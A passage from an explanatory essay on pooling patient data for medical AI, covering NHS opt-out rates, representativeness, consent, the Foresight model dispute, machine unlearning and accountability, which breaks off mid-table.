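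A hospital with 500 suitable records stands to gain the most from the shared model but is the least able to change it. It may have too few examples to adapt the model reliably and no staff who know how. It may also not be allowed to adapt the model if its partners or a software supplier keep the weights private. Local adaptation therefore works best for the institutions that already had the most influence, the pattern Peltonen and Chomutare warned about. A network could reduce the problem by paying for engineers to help smaller members adapt the model, similar to the way full partners support the others in Peltonen and Chomutare's proposal.

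Adaptation can also bring back a hospital's bad habits. If the small hospital treats few patients intensively because it lacks beds, further training on its records will teach the model that this is normal care. The hospital's disagreement with its partners might have been the first sign that its patients weren't getting the care they needed. Before choosing between the shared and adapted models, a hospital should therefore compare them on the same patients and have its clinicians review the cases where they differ.

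Some choices are difficult to undo at any site. Burkhart and colleagues used only Beth Israel's training data to set their model's vocabulary of 1,344 codes and the boundaries between high and low test results, then applied both to the other two health systems. They acknowledge that this may have affected the institutions differently. The model would have had no code for anything that Chicago recorded but Beth Israel did not, and further training in Chicago could not have added one without a change to the vocabulary. A hospital joining a network should ask to see the shared format before the first round, while its partners can still add to it.

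## Representativeness: three meanings and what each requires

People who call a data pool representative may mean one of three things. A pool is statistically representative if its records come from a mix of people that resembles the population. It is politically representative if the people its models affect have a say in decisions about the pool. Evaluative representation applies to the finished model, whose value priorities should cover the range held by the people it affects. A hospital group that has corrected its sampling may still have done nothing about who makes the decisions or which values the model prioritises.

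### One case for each meaning

NHS records are close to statistically representative. The health service is open to everyone in England, so its data cover almost the whole population before anyone opts out (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018, *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*). If a company trained a model on all these records to predict which patients would be expensive, the training data would include every group in the right proportion. But patients would have had no part in choosing that target, and the model would rank them by cost regardless of what they cared about.

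*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three disability organisations achieved a form of political representation. Each organisation chose 400 photographs of its community for training and testing AI image generators, then wrote the terms on which others could use them. The photographs show what each organisation considers a good portrayal, so they are not a cross-section of disabled people. The study did not test whether a model trained on the photographs would reflect the organisations' priorities.

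The closest real example of evaluative representation is the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, in which fine-tuning often moved the models' answers closer to people's. The people who supplied the choices had no control over the models, and nobody had selected the models' original training text to mirror a population. The match was only partial, because the models' advice varied less than people's choices do.

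### Who is missing from real pools

Pools of volunteers can be very unrepresentative. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.5% took part. Fry and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 2017 that participants were more likely than non-participants to be older, female and from less deprived areas, and that they were healthier than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, death rates were lower than in the general population by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women. A model trained to predict survival from these volunteers alone would greatly overestimate it for everyone else.

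The American All of Us programme deliberately recruits people whom medical research has neglected. Of the 245,388 participants whose genomes it described in *Nature* in 2024, 77% came from historically under-represented communities, and 46% belonged to under-represented racial and ethnic minorities. This gives researchers enough records to study smaller groups. But the participants are volunteers, so the programme may miss people within those groups who distrust research or don't have time to take part.

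England's health service includes a patient's records unless the patient objects, which leaves far fewer people out. The national opt-out rate was 5.62% on May 31, 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. In August the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* that this is about 0.1% of the population.

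*NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports, from the NHS's own figures, that the opt-out rate rose from 2.77% at the end of May 2021 to 4.97% a month later, after another 1.34 million people had opted out. The recent rise is small by comparison. Frith's letter put the rate before the 2021 jump at below 1%, which is lower than the NHS figures show.

The national rate conceals differences between groups:

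| Group | Opt-out rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under 10 | 1.38% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| People aged 30–39 | 6.37% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| People aged 90 and over | 2.77% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| Women and girls | 5.53% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| Men and boys | 4.41% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| Patients in Doncaster (lowest area) | 2.31% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
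| Patients in Oldham (highest area) | 11.35% | June 2021 | Tazare and colleagues |
| Black outpatients | 4.61% | 2015–16 | Piel and colleagues |
| White outpatients | 2.87% | 2015–16 | Piel and colleagues |
| Asian outpatients | 1.91% | 2015–16 | Piel and colleagues |

Deprivation matters less than it does in UK Biobank. In 2017, Piel and colleagues found slightly lower opt-out rates at GP practices in the most deprived areas, and in 2021 Tazare and colleagues found no clear trend. Both studies measured deprivation by the practice's neighbourhood, which is only a rough guide to patients' circumstances.

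The figures on ethnicity are a decade old and predate both the current opt-out system and the rise in 2021. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* covers age, gender, area and deprivation but not ethnicity. In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 adults by Understanding Patient Data, people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they had opted out. But women in the survey were less likely than men to say so, which contradicts the official counts, so the survey is a poor substitute for actual opt-out counts by ethnicity.

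### How unequal opt-out changes a group's share

Suppose a minority group makes up 100 of every 1,000 people. If 20% of the group and 5% of everyone else opt out, 80 members of the group and 855 other people remain in the pool. The group's share falls from 10% to 80 / 935, or about 8.6%.

The real differences in England are mostly smaller than this. An ethnic group that made up 4% of outpatients in 2015–16 and opted out at the same rate as Black patients would have made up about 3.9% of the pool.

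A developer can restore the group's share by reweighting, which means counting some records more heavily than others. Each record gets a weight of 1 divided by the proportion of its group that stayed:

- minority group: 1 / 0.80 = 1.25
- everyone else: 1 / 0.95 = 1.053

The 80 remaining members of the minority now count as 100 people and the other 855 people count as 900, so the minority is back to 10% of the total. In training, the developer can multiply each record's penalty by its weight or sample records in proportion to their weights.

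This works only if the people who left resemble the members of their group who stayed. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the minority group have a history of severe depression. They worry more than others about who might read their records. Of these 30, 15 opt out, as do 5 of the other 70.

| | Population | Pool | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Of whom, people with severe depression | 30 | 15 | 19 |
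| Everyone else | 900 | 855 | 900 |

Reweighting restores the group's size, but its rate of depression appears to be 19% instead of 30%, because the 80 people standing in for 100 were healthier to begin with. A developer who knew the opt-out rate among people with depression could give them a larger weight. Developers rarely know this, because opting out removes the record that would show who had the illness. Tazare and colleagues had separate counts by age, sex and area, but could not see, for example, how many young women in Oldham had opted out.

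Opt-outs can also distort the apparent links between illnesses. Tazare and colleagues constructed an example in which anxiety has no connection with a rare cancer, but both affect whether a patient opts out. Researchers who study the remaining records might then find an association that doesn't exist in the full population, and a model trained on those records could learn it too.

### How much damage opt-outs do

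medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, thinks researchers exaggerate these problems. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026) argues that opt-outs have had no material effect, since researchers would have publicised any harm they found. The group adds that even NHS England reported no effect when it used GP data to help decide who got Covid boosters.

The lack of published harm is fairly weak evidence, because researchers would need the missing records to measure any harm. But a simple calculation supports medConfidential's position on most national questions. Suppose 10% of the patients in a pool have an illness, and the people missing from the pool have it twice as often. With 5.62% missing, the true rate would be 10.6%, so the pool's figure is only slightly too low. With the share missing in Oldham in 2021, the true rate would be 11.1%. If 94.5%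 were missing, as among the people invited to join UK Biobank, it would be more than 19%.

Opt-outs cause more trouble in studies of rare illnesses and small areas. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study that uses 10 million adults' records to look for a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete records, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random and to 71% if 20% do. Piel and colleagues reported that 24 of the 6,854 GP practices with usable figures had opt-out rates above 50% in December 2017. A study of pollution near one of those practices could have missed most of the people exposed to it.

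### From representative records to representative values

Many people hope that a pool which includes everyone will produce a model that reflects everyone's values. The argument has four premises:

1. The pool contains the same mix of people as the population.
2. Each person's record expresses that person's priorities for their own care.
3. Training carries those priorities into the model in the same proportions.
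4. The model's advice reflects the whole mix, including views that only a minority holds.

If all four were true, the model would be representative in the evaluative sense. More complete data can satisfy only the first.

The second premise is the weakest. A medical record mostly contains what professionals decided to do and what the health system would pay for. A prescription shows that a doctor prescribed a drug, but seldom whether the patient wanted it, accepted it reluctantly or never heard about the alternative. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review by Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), lists biased past decisions and unrepresentative samples as separate reasons that models learn to treat groups unequally.

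A complete national dataset can still misrepresent what patients want. In a hypothetical country where nobody has opted out, 10,000 people die each year of a certain illness. Of these, 7,000 would prefer to die at home, but the health service can provide home care for only 3,000, so 7,000 die in hospital. A model trained on all 10,000 records will predict a hospital death for 70% of similar patients, although 70% wanted to die at home. If 5.62% of the patients had opted out at random, the prediction would be nearly the same.

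Suppose the country doubles its home-care places to 6,000. Within a few years the records will show that most patients die at home, and a model trained on those records will predict this, even though patients' wishes have not changed. The first model had learned the capacity of the health service, and better sampling could not have turned that into a measure of what patients wanted.

The premise is sometimes true. Some records include refusals of treatment, advance decisions about resuscitation, or a patient's choice between two drugs after a proper discussion. These are evidence of preferences, though only about the options offered. Clinicians could make records more useful by writing down what the patient wanted as well as what happened. Researchers could then test the premise by asking a sample of patients about their wishes before treatment and comparing the answers with the records and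 the model's predictions.

The last two premises can also fail when the records do contain preferences. Weighting hospitals by size can change the proportions in a federated network, and software that always recommends the most likely option can hide a minority's preference altogether. Physicians also disagree about how much weight autonomy deserves, so the records mix several professional views with whatever they reveal about patients.

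Statistical representation still matters because a model trained on data from few patients like you is more likely to be wrong about you. Most research on fairness concerns this kind of failure. Of the 38 studies of federated learning in healthcare that Mir and colleagues reviewed, 32 addressed fairness, usually by comparing a model's performance across hospitals or groups of patients. Only four considered people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Even a model that performs equally well for every group could give all of them advice that reflects somebody else's priorities.

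### What public panels recommend and who listens

Millions of patients cannot discuss every project, so political representation usually depends on a smaller group. Citizens' juries seek a cross-section of the public. McKay and colleagues explain that patient involvement groups instead look for "typical" members, who share a relevant experience such as surviving cancer. A survivor may notice problems that a cross-section would miss, but patients' interests can differ from the public's.

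Critics say patient groups draw too heavily on white, older, middle-class and well-educated people. McKay and colleagues nevertheless expect these groups to have more influence than juries, because their members stay longer and get to know the decision-makers.

A British exercise in March and April 2026 aimed for a cross-section. The research company Ipsos ran three workshops for the Health Foundation, a charity, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They wanted:

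- AI tools at least as accurate as the relevant clinician would be with enough time
- human oversight, especially of diagnosis
- stricter rules for riskier uses
- continuous monitoring, with clear accountability and a regulator able to intervene

They also put safety ahead of speed, although they valued shorter waits. A developer or regulator could act on this value priority by requiring higher accuracy before release and accepting the delay.

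A panel of 78 cannot include everyone who might be affected. If the organisers had picked people at random, there would have been a 46% chance of including no one from a group that made up 1% of the population. About one person in 20 in the UK has a rare disease, so about four participants might have had one, probably each a different disease. Targeted engagement can fill some of these gaps. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, commissioned the charity coalition National Voices to consult young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. National Voices' *MHRA AI and regulation engagement report* says these groups broadly supported AI in healthcare if it came with safeguards and human oversight.

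Nobody had to follow the workshop participants' advice, and the commission they were advising could itself only make recommendations. The MHRA set it up in September 2025 to propose new rules for AI in healthcare, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes it as a "non-statutory advisory body". The commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, the same day as the Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), which combines the workshops with national polling. The commission called for stronger enforcement powers, as the participants had in effect done, and for an approach to telling patients when AI is part of their care. According to MHRA's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the government and the regulator would "carefully consider" the proposals and respond later.

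An earlier exercise dealt with health data more directly. In 2024, NHS England and the health department hired a research agency to run a national public engagement programme that covered the opt-out. NHS England's *The opt out landscape and patient choice* (2025) presents the results as the public's recommendations and states that they are not government policy. The government later said, in reply to a petition, that the 2025 recommendations "will shape changes" to the opt-out (repetition.me, *Have your say on government e-petitions*). This is a stronger promise than most panels get, but ministers can still choose which recommendations to use.

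Organisers can also limit a panel's influence through the questions they ask. medConfidential complains that the programme left out the option of giving patients their full legal rights over their data, and calls parts of it little more than "push polls", surveys designed to steer the answers. The group has campaigned against the health service's data policies for years, so its account is partisan. But McKay and colleagues raise the same concern about citizens' juries in general, because the researchers who run them usually set the terms of debate.

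### Disability organisations that wrote their own terms

The organisations that Choksi and colleagues worked with had more direct power because they held the data and could set conditions on its use. They represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Each sent a project leader to an interview, a 90-minute class on data licences and an hour-long session in which the leader built a licence clause by clause.

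All three started from a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt a work if they credit its owner and share the results on the same terms. They then added conditions that reflected their own histories:

- A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments, many of whose members are children, allowed research and AI training but prohibited changes to the images. People had previously turned pictures of disabled people into memes.
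- The second organisation accepted a wide range of uses as long as they reflected its values. It prohibited discriminatory profiling, facial recognition and attempts to identify the people in the photographs.
- The third, a large organisation of people with dwarfism, prohibited all pharmaceutical and entertainment uses, including medical research and circus performance. Its licence says of its members, "we do not wish to be altered or changed."

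The last condition in the organisation's licence states a priority that the organisation had defended for years. A survey of hospital records would not have produced it. The records would show which treatments people with dwarfism had received, and a developer might reasonably infer that they wanted more of those treatments.

It is less clear that the licences represent whole communities. Each organisation had one project leader in the licensing work, and the leader from the dwarfism organisation worried about leading "my community astray". That organisation's membership is large and varied, and had already split over the organisation's public support for Black Lives Matter. Some members may want medical research that could relieve pain or prevent complications, but a licence that rejects such research would bind them too. The ban would also keep these photographs out of medical datasets,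 where people with dwarfism may already be scarce, so a decision that improves political representation can make statistical representation worse.

The organisations did not control every important choice. Their contracts provided funding, and the researchers, three of whom work at Microsoft, asked them to publish the finished datasets openly. So by the time the project leaders could decide how other people might use the photographs, the project had already settled on releasing them. One leader still wanted to know whether her organisation could insist on approving each request.

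Enforcement is the main weakness. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would comply, and the researchers could not promise that anyone would monitor compliance. Some terms may also conflict with the underlying licence, since a standard Creative Commons licence of this type explicitly permits adaptation and commercial use. A company that trained a model on the photographs could exploit that ambiguity, and a small charity would have to discover the misuse and pay for lawyers before a court could settle the dispute. An access body could protect such a group better by keeping the images in a secure data environment and letting the group refuse individual projects, but fewer developers would then use the images to improve how AI portrays disabled people.

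## Consent: what people agreed to and what they can take back

The disability organisations could set terms because they knew before training began that developers would use their photographs for AI. Patients seldom know this in advance. Many agreed to research years before anyone thought of the model, and many more never agreed to anything.

### What each form of consent lets a person foresee

Specific consent covers one named project. A patient can learn its purpose, who will run it and perhaps what the model will predict, but not how the finished model will behave, because nobody has trained it yet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks whether such consent also lets researchers put her data into a general scientific model with unforeseen uses. It is hard to see how it could cover that use if the consent form named one disease and one team.

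Broad consent covers a whole field of future research, usually with a committee to approve each use. UK Biobank's volunteers gave this kind of consent between 2006 and 2010. They could know that the research would concern health and that somebody would oversee access, but they could not have pictured a model that simulates a patient's future, because most such models use a network design first published in 2017.

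Under dynamic consent, participants decide on each new proposal through an app or website and can change their minds. MIDATA's account holders, who choose which studies may use their records, do something close to this. Participants can judge a model fairly well if they are asked after the developer has chosen a target, and better still after testing. But people tire of being asked, and when they stop answering, the organisers have to treat their silence as a yes or a no.

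In collective consent, a group decides for its members, as Salus Coop does through its common licence. A group can pay for a lawyer or a statistician and demand test results, so it may understand a model better than any member could alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* supports collective decisions in some contexts, because a finding about an ethnic or geographic population can lead to stigma or discrimination. But the group's decision binds even members who disagree.

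Under an opt-out, the steward uses the data unless the person objects. People can know only what the steward has publicised, and the steward cannot tell who approves and who never heard they had a choice.

Stewards may also use records without consent after de-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers. Patients may then have no decision to make and may learn about a model from the news, which is roughly what happened with Foresight.

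### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight, like Comet, predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained it in NHS England's secure data environment, under a programme approved for COVID-19 research. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (King's College London, 2025) announced the project on May 7.

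NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events, including admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medications, from about 57 million people. The records cover November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025), reports that the model has 243 million weights and took four days to train on eight graphics processors.

The researchers' main argument, as Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the work, put it, was that a model meant to benefit all patients must be trained on data from all of them, including minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. They also pointed to their safeguards. The records and the model stayed inside the secure environment, and Amazon and Databricks, which supplied computing power, could see neither. Members of the public helped to review and approve the project.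 One of the aims on Ellershaw's slides was to "stimulate the debate" about how the NHS should use its data.

On May 29, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and recommending that it refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on June 4 that NHS England had agreed to the pause while its data protection officer conducted a review.

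In July, the campaign group medConfidential, a party to the dispute, set out its case for the ICO in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It mainly criticised NHS England and HDR UK, the institute whose data science centre had arranged the researchers' access. The critics made three complaints, some stronger than others.

### Whether the purpose changed

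The announcement described a model that could predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, and so shift the NHS towards prevention. It also said that the data were available for COVID-19 research and that the model was restricted to that research. medConfidential says that the original press briefing barely mentioned this limit and that organisations edited their web pages to stress it after the dispute began.

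The researchers can reply that the two descriptions are compatible. Ellershaw's slides describe tests of the model's predictions for 2023 and for the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection, across about 1,500 diseases. The stated aim was to predict the pandemic's direct and indirect effects. A heart attack in 2023 could be an indirect effect, for example if the patient had missed check-ups during a lockdown.

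On that reading, though, research on almost any illness since 2020 could count as COVID-19 research, so the restriction would exclude very little. The slides also list preventive care, demand forecasting and simulated clinical trials as potential uses. Foresight was trained to predict everything in a patient's record, which made it general from the start, and only the rules about who may use it kept it to COVID-19.

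### Whether GPs were told

David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train Foresight. NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. Both statements may be true. medConfidential says official minutes show that the group discussed the wider programme in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential could not find any mention of it in the group's minutes.

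The wider programme covered more than 100 projects. HDR UK's centre had its own board to approve them, so a new project could start without going to the GP group or to NHS England's independent advisers.

RCGP (2025) objected on behalf of GPs as data controllers. A practice that does not know about a use of its patients' data cannot explain it to them or object for them, so the complaint holds even if the project was lawful COVID-19 research.

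NHS England's later decisions suggest it also saw a problem with the process. medConfidential cites minutes from June 5, 2025, that record the suspension of Foresight and the end of the separate approval route. A week later, the independent advisers did not support most of the centre's pending projects. When they considered revised applications, they told NHS England to review any future amendments to make sure the projects stayed within the COVID-19 rules.

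### Whether opt-outs applied

The project excluded patients who had told their GP practice not to share their data, according to the news site DESIblitz, but other opt-outs did not apply because the data were de-identified. The site quotes NHS England's claim that the project was "not using personal data and GDPR would therefore not apply". About 5% of patients, nearly three million people in a population of 57 million, had registered the national opt-out by then, and many of them may have assumed they had refused.

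medConfidential gives another reason why the national opt-out did not apply. The pandemic rules made an exception to it, which the group accepts was legitimate for pandemic work. On this account, the third complaint depends on the first, because a project that was not really about COVID-19 might not qualify for the exception.

NHS England's argument from de-identification is weaker. The steward replaced names and NHS numbers with a code, but the code still links each person's medical events. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them and could search the records could find the rest of her history. ICO guidance treats data with this kind of code as personal data. The secure environment makes such a search unlikely, but it does not make the records anonymous.

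### What happened after the pause

Most of what is known about the outcome of the ICO's inquiry comes from medConfidential, one of the complainants. Its article *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO considered NHS England, not HDR UK, to be the data controller, so the complaint lost its basis. It adds that the ICO accepted Foresight as a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurances. Yet the article mentions a finding that the team had not followed NHS England's rules.

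Outsiders cannot easily resolve this. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) notes that the investigation report seems not to be public. The regulator withheld part of the information when asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to its disclosure log (ICO, 2025).

The team published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model and run initial evaluations before the pause. They had not yet asked to export the results, so NHS England's staff had not checked any for release. There is still no good public evidence of how well the national model predicts anything.

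medConfidential asks what the claims of success in 2025 were based on. The question is fair for NHS England, whose case study says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It is less damaging to the university announcement, which mostly described hopes and cited published results from an earlier version in two NHS trusts. The preprint itself calls for transparent governance, continuing engagement with the public and professionals, and tests in real clinical settings.

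The group also argues that HDR UK must have controlled the data, because its centre is the first contact the preprint gives for would-be users. A contact address is weak evidence of who makes decisions, though the centre's separate approvals board is stronger.

Foresight was still paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint. In 2026, an official Direction authorised wider reuse of the GP data collected for the pandemic. The Direction may make similar projects easier to approve, but it came after Foresight's training and is not evidence of what patients had expected. Anyone who had relied on the "COVID only" promise would have to notice the change and then object.

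### What an opt-out reveals about trust

Opt-out counts are one of the few measures of what patients do about data sharing, rather than what they say in surveys. They are crude, though, because the NHS records refusals but not the reasons for them. Suppose 100 people opt out, 40 because of a particular supplier, 30 because they dislike commercial research and 30 because they don't want their data used in any research. Changing the supplier might bring back the first 40, but nobody could work that out from the total.

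James Frith wrote to MPs about 60,000 new opt-outs in England in 2026. Frith also mentioned a smaller rise, of about 20,000, when the NHS announced its Federated Data Platform in 2023. Stanciuc reports that Frith wrote, "I am concerned about mistrust of Palantir," the platform's main supplier. Frith attributed the latest rise to media interest and not to anything the programme had done.

In July, Stan (2026) reported in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* that NHS England had admitted its paperwork failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable records. Coverage of patient data in general was more mixed. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) classed 45% of 1,329 articles as positive and 43% as negative, but warned that this apparent balance was misleading. The timing makes distrust of Palantir a plausible cause of the rise,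 although the counts alone cannot prove it.

The national opt-out covers research and planning, but not the use of a patient's record for their own care. Hospitals use the Federated Data Platform for tasks such as scheduling operations, so people who opted out because of Palantir may have withdrawn from medical research while the platform still processes their records.

Ministers do not have to act on the signal. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the government had until December 2026 to decide whether to extend the platform's contract beyond March 2027. Two parliamentary committees had recommended against an extension. NHS England and Palantir maintain that the platform is improving services.

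The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, who advises the government on the use of health data, wrote to Frith in October. As National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) summarises it, Byrne's letter made three recommendations:

- give substantial weight to public and professional trust when evaluating suppliers
- base decisions on clear, objective evidence of benefits and limitations, and be open to challenge
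- address concerns about dependence on one supplier and control of the data, and consider open standards and open-source technology

Byrne strongly supported the platform's aims and did not recommend for or against the contract. The first recommendation matters most for consent because it treats distrust as a reason to reconsider the supplier, not just as a communications problem. The NHS could learn more from opt-outs by inviting people to say why they are opting out.

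Booth and Smith (2026), who campaign against the government's plans, also warn in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* that politicians could weaken the opt-out or make people register it again. This is a prediction, but the history of the pandemic data shows that a promise about how data will be used can change after the data is collected.

### The European opt-out and its exceptions

The European Health Data Space will give patients a clearer right to opt out of secondary use of their data. Under Article 71 of the regulation, they can do so at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. The right also covers records that use codes instead of names, as long as somebody can still identify whose record it is. Developers of a European version of Foresight could not have ignored opt-outs simply because the data were de-identified.

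Countries may create exceptions by law. The applicant must be a public body with a public health mandate, or an organisation that carries out public health tasks or works for a public authority. The project must serve public or occupational health, policymaking, official statistics, or research for important reasons of public interest. The applicant must also be unable to get the data in time by other means. A company developing a product for itself would not qualify, but a company commissioned by a health ministry might.

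An opt-out also does not apply to permits that an access body has already granted. If a developer gets a ten-year permit in January 2030 and a patient opts out in March, the developer can keep using her record until 2040. Patients who want to keep their records out of a model therefore need to opt out before they know that it exists.

### Why a trained model is hard to correct

A steward can delete a patient's row from a database, but a trained model has no row to delete. Each training example changes many of the weights slightly, and every later change builds on that one, so nobody can point to the weights that contain one person's contribution. If the records were de-identified, the developer also cannot tell which one to remove unless someone has kept the key that links codes to people.

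Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been used. Developers have three main options:

| Method | What the developer does | Is the record's influence gone? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the record | Yes | Repeats the whole cost |
| Training in separable parts | Retrains only the part that used the record | Yes | Each part learns from fewer cases |
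| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the finished weights | Uncertain | Hard to verify, and may damage the model |

Full retraining can be practical for specialised models. Foresight took four days to train, so a team could retrain a model of that size every month, without the data of people who had withdrawn, using about 13% of the training machines' time. The team would also have to test each new version and make sure that hospitals replaced the old one. Nobody is likely to retrain a leading general-purpose model, at far greater cost, because one person has withdrawn.

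In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the records into groups, training a separate model on each group and combining the models' predictions. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's record, starting from a copy saved before training reached the record.

The saving disappears when many people leave. If the developer has divided the records at random into 20 equal groups and k people withdraw, the expected share of the models that needs retraining is

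1 − (1 − 1/20)^k

If the data is divided into 20 groups, with one model trained on each, one withdrawal affects 5% of the models, ten affect about 40% and 60 affect about 95%. A wave of withdrawals the size of England's recent one would affect them all. Dividing the data also undermines the reason for pooling it. With 200 cases of a rare disease, each model would train on only about ten. Bourtoule and colleagues' method made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on the much harder ImageNet photographs.

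Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model. In one common version, the developer reverses the usual training step for the unwanted records, so the model gets worse at predicting them. The developer also continues ordinary training on the remaining records to preserve the model's other abilities.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for making language models with seven billion weights forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' ability to reproduce the text or answer questions about it. But all except one caused severe privacy leakage, meaning that someone could still work out from a model's behaviour whether a text had been in its training data. The methods also tended to damage the models' general abilities and worked poorly when handling successive removal requests.

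Developers can also reverse apparent forgetting by accident. They often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that methods designed to remove knowledge while preserving a model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place before this compression and 83% after it.

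These experiments used text rather than patients' histories, and newer methods may do better. The results are still a good reason for a pool's steward to ask for proof before promising patients that a developer can remove their data from a model. For a small medical model, a promise to retrain without withdrawn data on a fixed schedule would be easier to keep and to check.

### Whether consent to research covers the model's values

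Some people may think that a patient who agrees to research has no grounds to complain about the model that results. The argument has three premises:

1. The patient agreed that researchers could train models on her record.
2. Someone who agrees to an activity accepts its ordinary results.
3. A model's value priorities are an ordinary result of training it.

The first premise is false for many of the people whose data is in Foresight, because they were never asked. Where people did agree, the second premise is reasonable for results they could foresee, such as a scar after surgery, but much less convincing for results that depend on what other people decide later. The third premise has the same problem, because a model's effective priorities also depend on its target, its later training and the threshold at which a hospital acts on its output, which may not exist when the patient signs.

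A better version of the argument treats consent as agreement to a process. Voters accept governments they voted against, and a patient could similarly accept whatever a fair research system produces. But voters can campaign beforehand and vote again afterwards, so the comparison works only if patients or their representatives have some influence over the model's target and permitted uses, and can reconsider once test results exist. Foresight's public contributors had some influence over the project's approval, which is more than many projects offer, but they approved it before anyone could examine the model's predictions.

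A woman with advanced kidney disease might agree to research because she wants doctors to catch the illness earlier in other people. A hospital later uses the model to suggest treatment. In the past records, 700 of 1,000 similar patients started dialysis and 300 chose care without it, so the model suggests dialysis. *Foresight* (2022), an early paper on the model, cautioned that its forecasts reflect historical common practice, which may not be best practice. Common practice also may not be what she wants, since she would rather spend less time in hospital, even if she might die sooner. She can consistently support the research and reject the priority that the model gives to treatment.

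Withdrawing her data would not help her. If she was one of the 300 and the developer retrained the model without her, its prediction of dialysis would rise from 70% to 70.07%, and it would reach 100% if all 300 withdrew. Perfect unlearning can protect the privacy of people who disagree with a model, but it makes the model less like them, as happened when the small hospital left the federated network.

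A separate decision at the point of care would be more useful. Her doctor could tell her that the suggestion came from software trained on past practice, explain the alternative and ask which she prefers. This would also protect patients who never contributed data, since the hospital uses the same tool on them and contributors could not consent for them.

It works only where the patient has a choice. If the hospital used the model to rank patients for a limited number of dialysis places, she could decline a place but could not opt out of the ranking without losing her chance of treatment. Another patient could lose a place because of a priority that neither patient had accepted, and would need a way to complain to someone with power over the model.

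## Accountability: who answers for what the model does

A patient who objects to a model's advice needs someone who has to respond and can do something about it. Accountability for a model therefore requires four things:

- an identified party responsible for each decision about the model
- a duty on that party to explain the decision
- a forum, such as a court, regulator or complaints panel, that can judge the explanation
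- a remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a change to the model

Legal liability covers only part of accountability. A court can order a liable party to pay compensation, but the claimant usually has to prove that somebody broke a legal duty and caused the harm. A hospital can be accountable without being liable, for example if it investigates a complaint, finds no negligence and still changes how it uses the model. An insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

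Accountability requires more of a developer than transparency does. A developer that publishes a description of its model lets outsiders see how it works, but does not have to answer their questions or correct anything. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, reported in the MHRA's announcement of the National Commission's recommendations that patients wanted "clear accountability if things go wrong".

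### One patient and six decision-makers

Suppose the three hospitals in the federated example start using their shared model. With each hospital weighted by size, the model predicts intensive treatment for 63% of patients with the illness, so the software suggests it for all of them. An 82-year-old woman arrives at the medium hospital, too breathless to say much. Two years earlier, she had told her GP that she would want comfort care, which relieves pain and breathlessness without trying to prolong life. The GP wrote this down, but the network's shared format has no field for patients' wishes. A busy doctor accepts the software's suggestion, and the woman spends her last 12 days on a ventilator.

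| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor (the large hospital) | Why it treats 70% of these patients intensively | How it records patients' wishes |
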